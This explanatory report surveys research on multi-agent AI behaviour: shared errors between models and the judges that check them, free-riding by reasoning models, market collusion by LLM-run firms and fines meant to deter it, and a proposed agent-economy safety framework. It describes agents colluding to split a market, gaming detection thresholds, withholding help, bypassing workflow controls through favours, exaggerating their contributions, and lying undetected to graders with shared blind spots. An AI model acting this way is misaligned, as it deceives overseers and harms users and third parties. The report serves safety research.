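Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues also had nine models judge written answers from 39 models, without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% right against 41%. The researchers found that judges tend to overrate models weaker than themselves because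 they mark shared mistakes as correct. Judges underrate stronger models because a judge that has the wrong answer will reject the right one.

More capable teams can still make fewer mistakes overall. Suppose a weak agent errs on 30% of questions and its checker makes the same mistake in 30% of those cases, so 9% of answers are undetected errors. If a more capable agent errs on only 10% of questions but its checker makes the same mistake in 60% of those cases, the figure falls to 6%. The user is better off, but the checker now catches only 4 errors per 100 questions instead of 21. A developer who relaxes other precautions because a second agent reviews the work is getting less protection from that review than before.

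Both studies rely mainly on multiple-choice questions and on models from before mid-2025. The studies measure gaps in knowledge and reasoning, and don't show whether two models would overlook the same safety limit. Goel and colleagues also stress that their findings are correlations. To show that similarity causes the bias in judging, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable.

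### Do reasoning models contribute less?

A more capable agent might also be a worse colleague if it realizes that it can benefit from others' efforts without contributing, which economists call free-riding. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Corrupted by Reasoning* with a public-goods game. Seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally.

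If all seven share one pot, each token an agent contributes earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only about 0.23 to that agent. Each agent therefore does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. If none of them contributes, each finishes the round with 20 tokens, whereas full contributions would give each 32. The agents could also choose to join a group whose members had extra tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing one another.

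| Model | Reasoning model? | Average contribution | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 51.4% |
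| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 69.3% |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model. One o1-mini agent wrote that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff. But the amount of reasoning may not be the cause, because o3-mini contributed more on average when set to reason for longer. The researchers could afford only one run each for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort. They deliberately gave the agents no goal, so an agent that kept its tokens wasn't disobeying an instruction.

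Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with 2026 models. The nearest follow-up, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), tested 25 models on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation.

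Over time, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger models about 70%. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, far more than the small GPT-5 models. These results don't fit a general rule that more capable models are more selfish.

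Whether a reasoning model cooperates depends heavily on its partner. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated far more with generous partners than with exploitative ones (average scores of 91.2 and 17.7). *SODE* (2026) found a similar difference, and traced some defections to models that calculated the payoff from a single turn without counting later turns.

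*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes agents for whom helping had no downside. Some were explicitly told to cooperate, yet some still withheld help. This is harder to defend than refusing to cooperate with an exploitative partner, which is often sensible. More capable models sometimes helped less, and their private reasoning suggested that they often did so deliberately because they had decided they were in a competition. Very small rewards for helping improved the behaviour of agents that understood the task but wouldn't cooperate, while explicit protocols helped those that struggled to carry it out.

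### Mixing models from different developers

If copies of one model share mistakes, the obvious response is to build teams from different models. The possible gain depends on how closely their errors are correlated. Suppose n agents each estimate a quantity, such as the weight of a ship, and the team takes the average. If every agent has the same bias b and variance σ², and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, the average has an expected squared error of

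b² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With no bias, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, five agents have an error of 0.68, and adding more agents cannot bring it below 0.6. If the correlation is 0.2, five agents have an error of 0.36, so a small varied team can beat a huge uniform one. But variety does not reduce a bias that all the agents share.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) found that teams of identical models do hit such a ceiling on estimation tasks. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) supports mixing models more directly. It describes a method that chooses team members for their individual quality and for how little their errors overlap. Across several benchmarks, these teams consistently did better than teams chosen for quality alone.

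That result supports measuring the overlap instead of just picking models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were random and independent, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview, but in the simulation about 20% got none. Some of this agreement is reasonable because some applicants are unsuited to the job, but the models' rankings clearly weren't independent.

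There is much less evidence about what mixed teams lose in coordination. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until the ninth round, then never in the last, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, so in a mixed team, a partner like Gemini could exploit it. Working teams might also have more ordinary problems, such as writing handover notes differently. To measure the trade-off, researchers could give mixed and uniform teams of equal individual ability the same long task, and count shared errors and lost instructions separately.

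### Fines in a simulated market

A more varied team may still collude if its members profit from it. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether outside penalties could prevent collusion in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The market had two firms, and each could make two products.

The firms are tempted to divide the market because each earns more that way. Suppose each of the two products costs 40 per unit to make and sells for 100 minus half the total output of that product. If the firms compete in both products, each makes 40 units of each, the price is 60, and each firm earns 1,600 per round. If each firm makes only one product and leaves the other to its rival, each makes 60 units, the price rises to 70, and each earns 1,800. The agents running the firms couldn't message each other,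 but they could see past quantities, prices and profits, and they often ended up dividing the market this way.

The researchers compared three versions of the market. The first had no rules against collusion, and the second banned it in each agent's prompt. The third had a "governance graph", a public document that lists the states a firm can be in and what moves it from one to another. A firm suspected of collusion went from active to warned, then fined, then suspended. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. Firms could return to good standing by competing again.

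An ordinary program, not a language model, looked for signs of collusion in the public market data, such as a firm concentrating on one product. It never changed a firm's production decision, though a suspended firm had to stop producing. The penalty should deter a firm that cares only about profit if

probability of penalty × size of penalty ≥ gain from collusion.

In the example above, the gain is 200 per round. If collusion leads to a penalty half the time, the penalty must cost the firm at least 400 to offset that gain.

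The market pairs used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three pairs had two copies of the same model, and three combined different models. The researchers ran each version of the market 90 times and scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

| | No rules | Written ban | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, all pairs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
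| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score, two GPT-5 Minis | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Average score, two Grok-4 Fasts | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |

The written ban barely changed the overall average score. It seemed to help the Grok pair, but the GPT-5 Mini pair colluded more with the ban than without it. Fines lowered the score of all six pairs. Pairing models from different developers didn't help, since without rules the mixed pairs averaged 3.22 and the uniform pairs 2.98.

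The agents did not always obey the rules. The program took some action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines, nearly five per run. About a quarter of the runs still ended with strong or severe collusion.

Another problem with the measurement is that the program fined firms for the same kinds of pattern that the researchers used to score collusion. A pair that found another way to keep prices high could avoid the fines and still score well. Proxy rewards in training have the same weakness. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recognise that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds. Total profits fell by 16%, which suggests some real increase in competition, but the fines may account for part of the fall.

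The experiment also can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the information that came with them. Under the governance graph, each firm received a notice every round with its current status and advice on how to recover. A useful follow-up would send the same notices without fines. If collusion fell just as much, specific and timely feedback would explain the drop.

Whether punishment helps seems to depend on who does the punishing. In experiments with people, letting group members punish one another raises contributions to a common pot. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that among AI agents it lowered contributions in four of the nine models it could compare. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also found lower final contributions at every model size it tested. The falls were small,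 between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, but in people the option to punish raised contributions by about 12. The agents tended to punish the members who gave the most, which may explain why punishment didn't help.

The content of a rule also matters. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents with separate tasks that did favours for one another. Each action was within the helper's permissions, but together the favours bypassed the workflow that was supposed to control them and sometimes harmed teams that weren't present. Rules that limited agents to their own tasks worked better than rules that only required them to redirect requests. Penalties for harm reduced harmful favours without ending cooperation.

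### A proposal for an economy of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose applying such rules on a much larger scale. They argue that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task that people routinely do, might first emerge from a network of specialised agents. No single agent would have all the abilities, so testing agents one at a time could miss it. The researchers therefore want safety rules for the market in which agents trade services, but they haven't tested the proposal.

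They describe four layers of protection: market rules, minimum standards for each agent, oversight, and law. Under the market rules, every agent would have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner. Before taking on a high-stakes job, it would have to deposit money, which it would lose if it acted maliciously or negligently. Agents would also pay a tiny charge for each interaction, which could discourage floods of requests like the one in Anthropic's bandwidth experiment.

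Tomašev and colleagues point out that safety checks cost money and take time, so careless agents could undercut careful ones unless customers pay more for certified agents. They add that human approval of important actions may be impractical if agents generate more requests than people can read.

The proposal depends on the layers failing in different cases. If four layers each miss 10% of harmful actions independently, one harmful action in 10,000 gets past all of them, but if they all miss the same actions, one in ten does. Tomašev and colleagues say their layers would be robust if the failures were largely uncorrelated, but they also suggest using AI judges to decide whether an agent has fulfilled a complex contract. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that such judges would favour agents that make the same mistakes as the judges. Anyone building this system would have to measure how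 often the layers fail together.

### Training agents to defer, or to stand firm

Developers can also try to use training to change how agents respond to one another, but the habits agents need conflict. Training subagents to accept assignments readily helps a team coordinate, but it may make them easier for strangers to recruit, as OpenAI believes happened before the Hugging Face attack. Agents that stick to their own goals are harder to recruit, but they may fight colleagues with incompatible instructions and be harder for people to correct.

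Anderson expects different kinds of group training to create different problems. Training that rewards a whole team for using few resources to finish a task may encourage agents to write very compressed messages that people would struggle to read. Rewarding each agent for its own contribution may lead agents to exaggerate what they did or hide useful work so that others can't build on it. Competitive training could teach agents to exploit rivals, and Claude's conduct in Vending Bench Arena may be an early example.

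Adding a grader model that penalises bad behaviour during training may not solve this. Anderson points out that if lying to a rival still earns more reward, an agent can gain by lying in ways the grader won't notice. Lying unnoticed would be easier if the grader had the same blind spots as the agent.

A developer could instead try to reward agents for telling legitimate requests from illegitimate ones. For example, training could include pairs of tasks in which an agent receives the same message telling it to drop its work and do something else, once from its orchestrator and once from an unknown agent. An agent that always obeys would get half of these tasks wrong, and so would one that always refuses. This training wouldn't cover every case, because a trusted agent can pass on a bad instruction without realising it. But Mythos 5's results in Anthropic's tests suggest that models can at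 least get better at judging whom to trust.

Knowing where the deference comes from would help. Anderson would be less worried if it came mostly from subagent training than if models had learned more generally that coordinating with others is a good way to get rewards. Developers can change how they train subagents, but models could learn the general lesson from almost any task that is easier with help.

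### What developers test before release

Before releasing their models, developers publish very little about how groups of them behave. When Anderson reviewed the subject in late August 2026, the only group tests in system cards were Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests of group capability in the card for Claude Opus 5. Later cards may contain more. Anthropic published its experiments with price-fixing, shared code and conflicting instructions in a separate research report.

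Neither kind of test reported in the cards covers the failure that Shen and colleagues found in teams of Opus 4.1. A capability test measures what a group can do, not whether it respects a limit that makes the job harder. Vending Bench Arena shows some of an agent's inclinations, but its businesses compete with one another, so it is weak evidence of how a team with one owner handles that owner's instructions.

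Companies that build teams from these models can't assume that a new version will behave like the old one. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and GPT-5 Mini only 6.3%, so a customer who moved from the first to the second would see defection nearly double, from 49.7% to 93.7%. Affonso's warning that the new model would defect 33 times as often overstates the change. Even so, a team that relied on its members to cooperate could stop working after a routine upgrade, and the customer would need to retest the whole team beforehand to find out.
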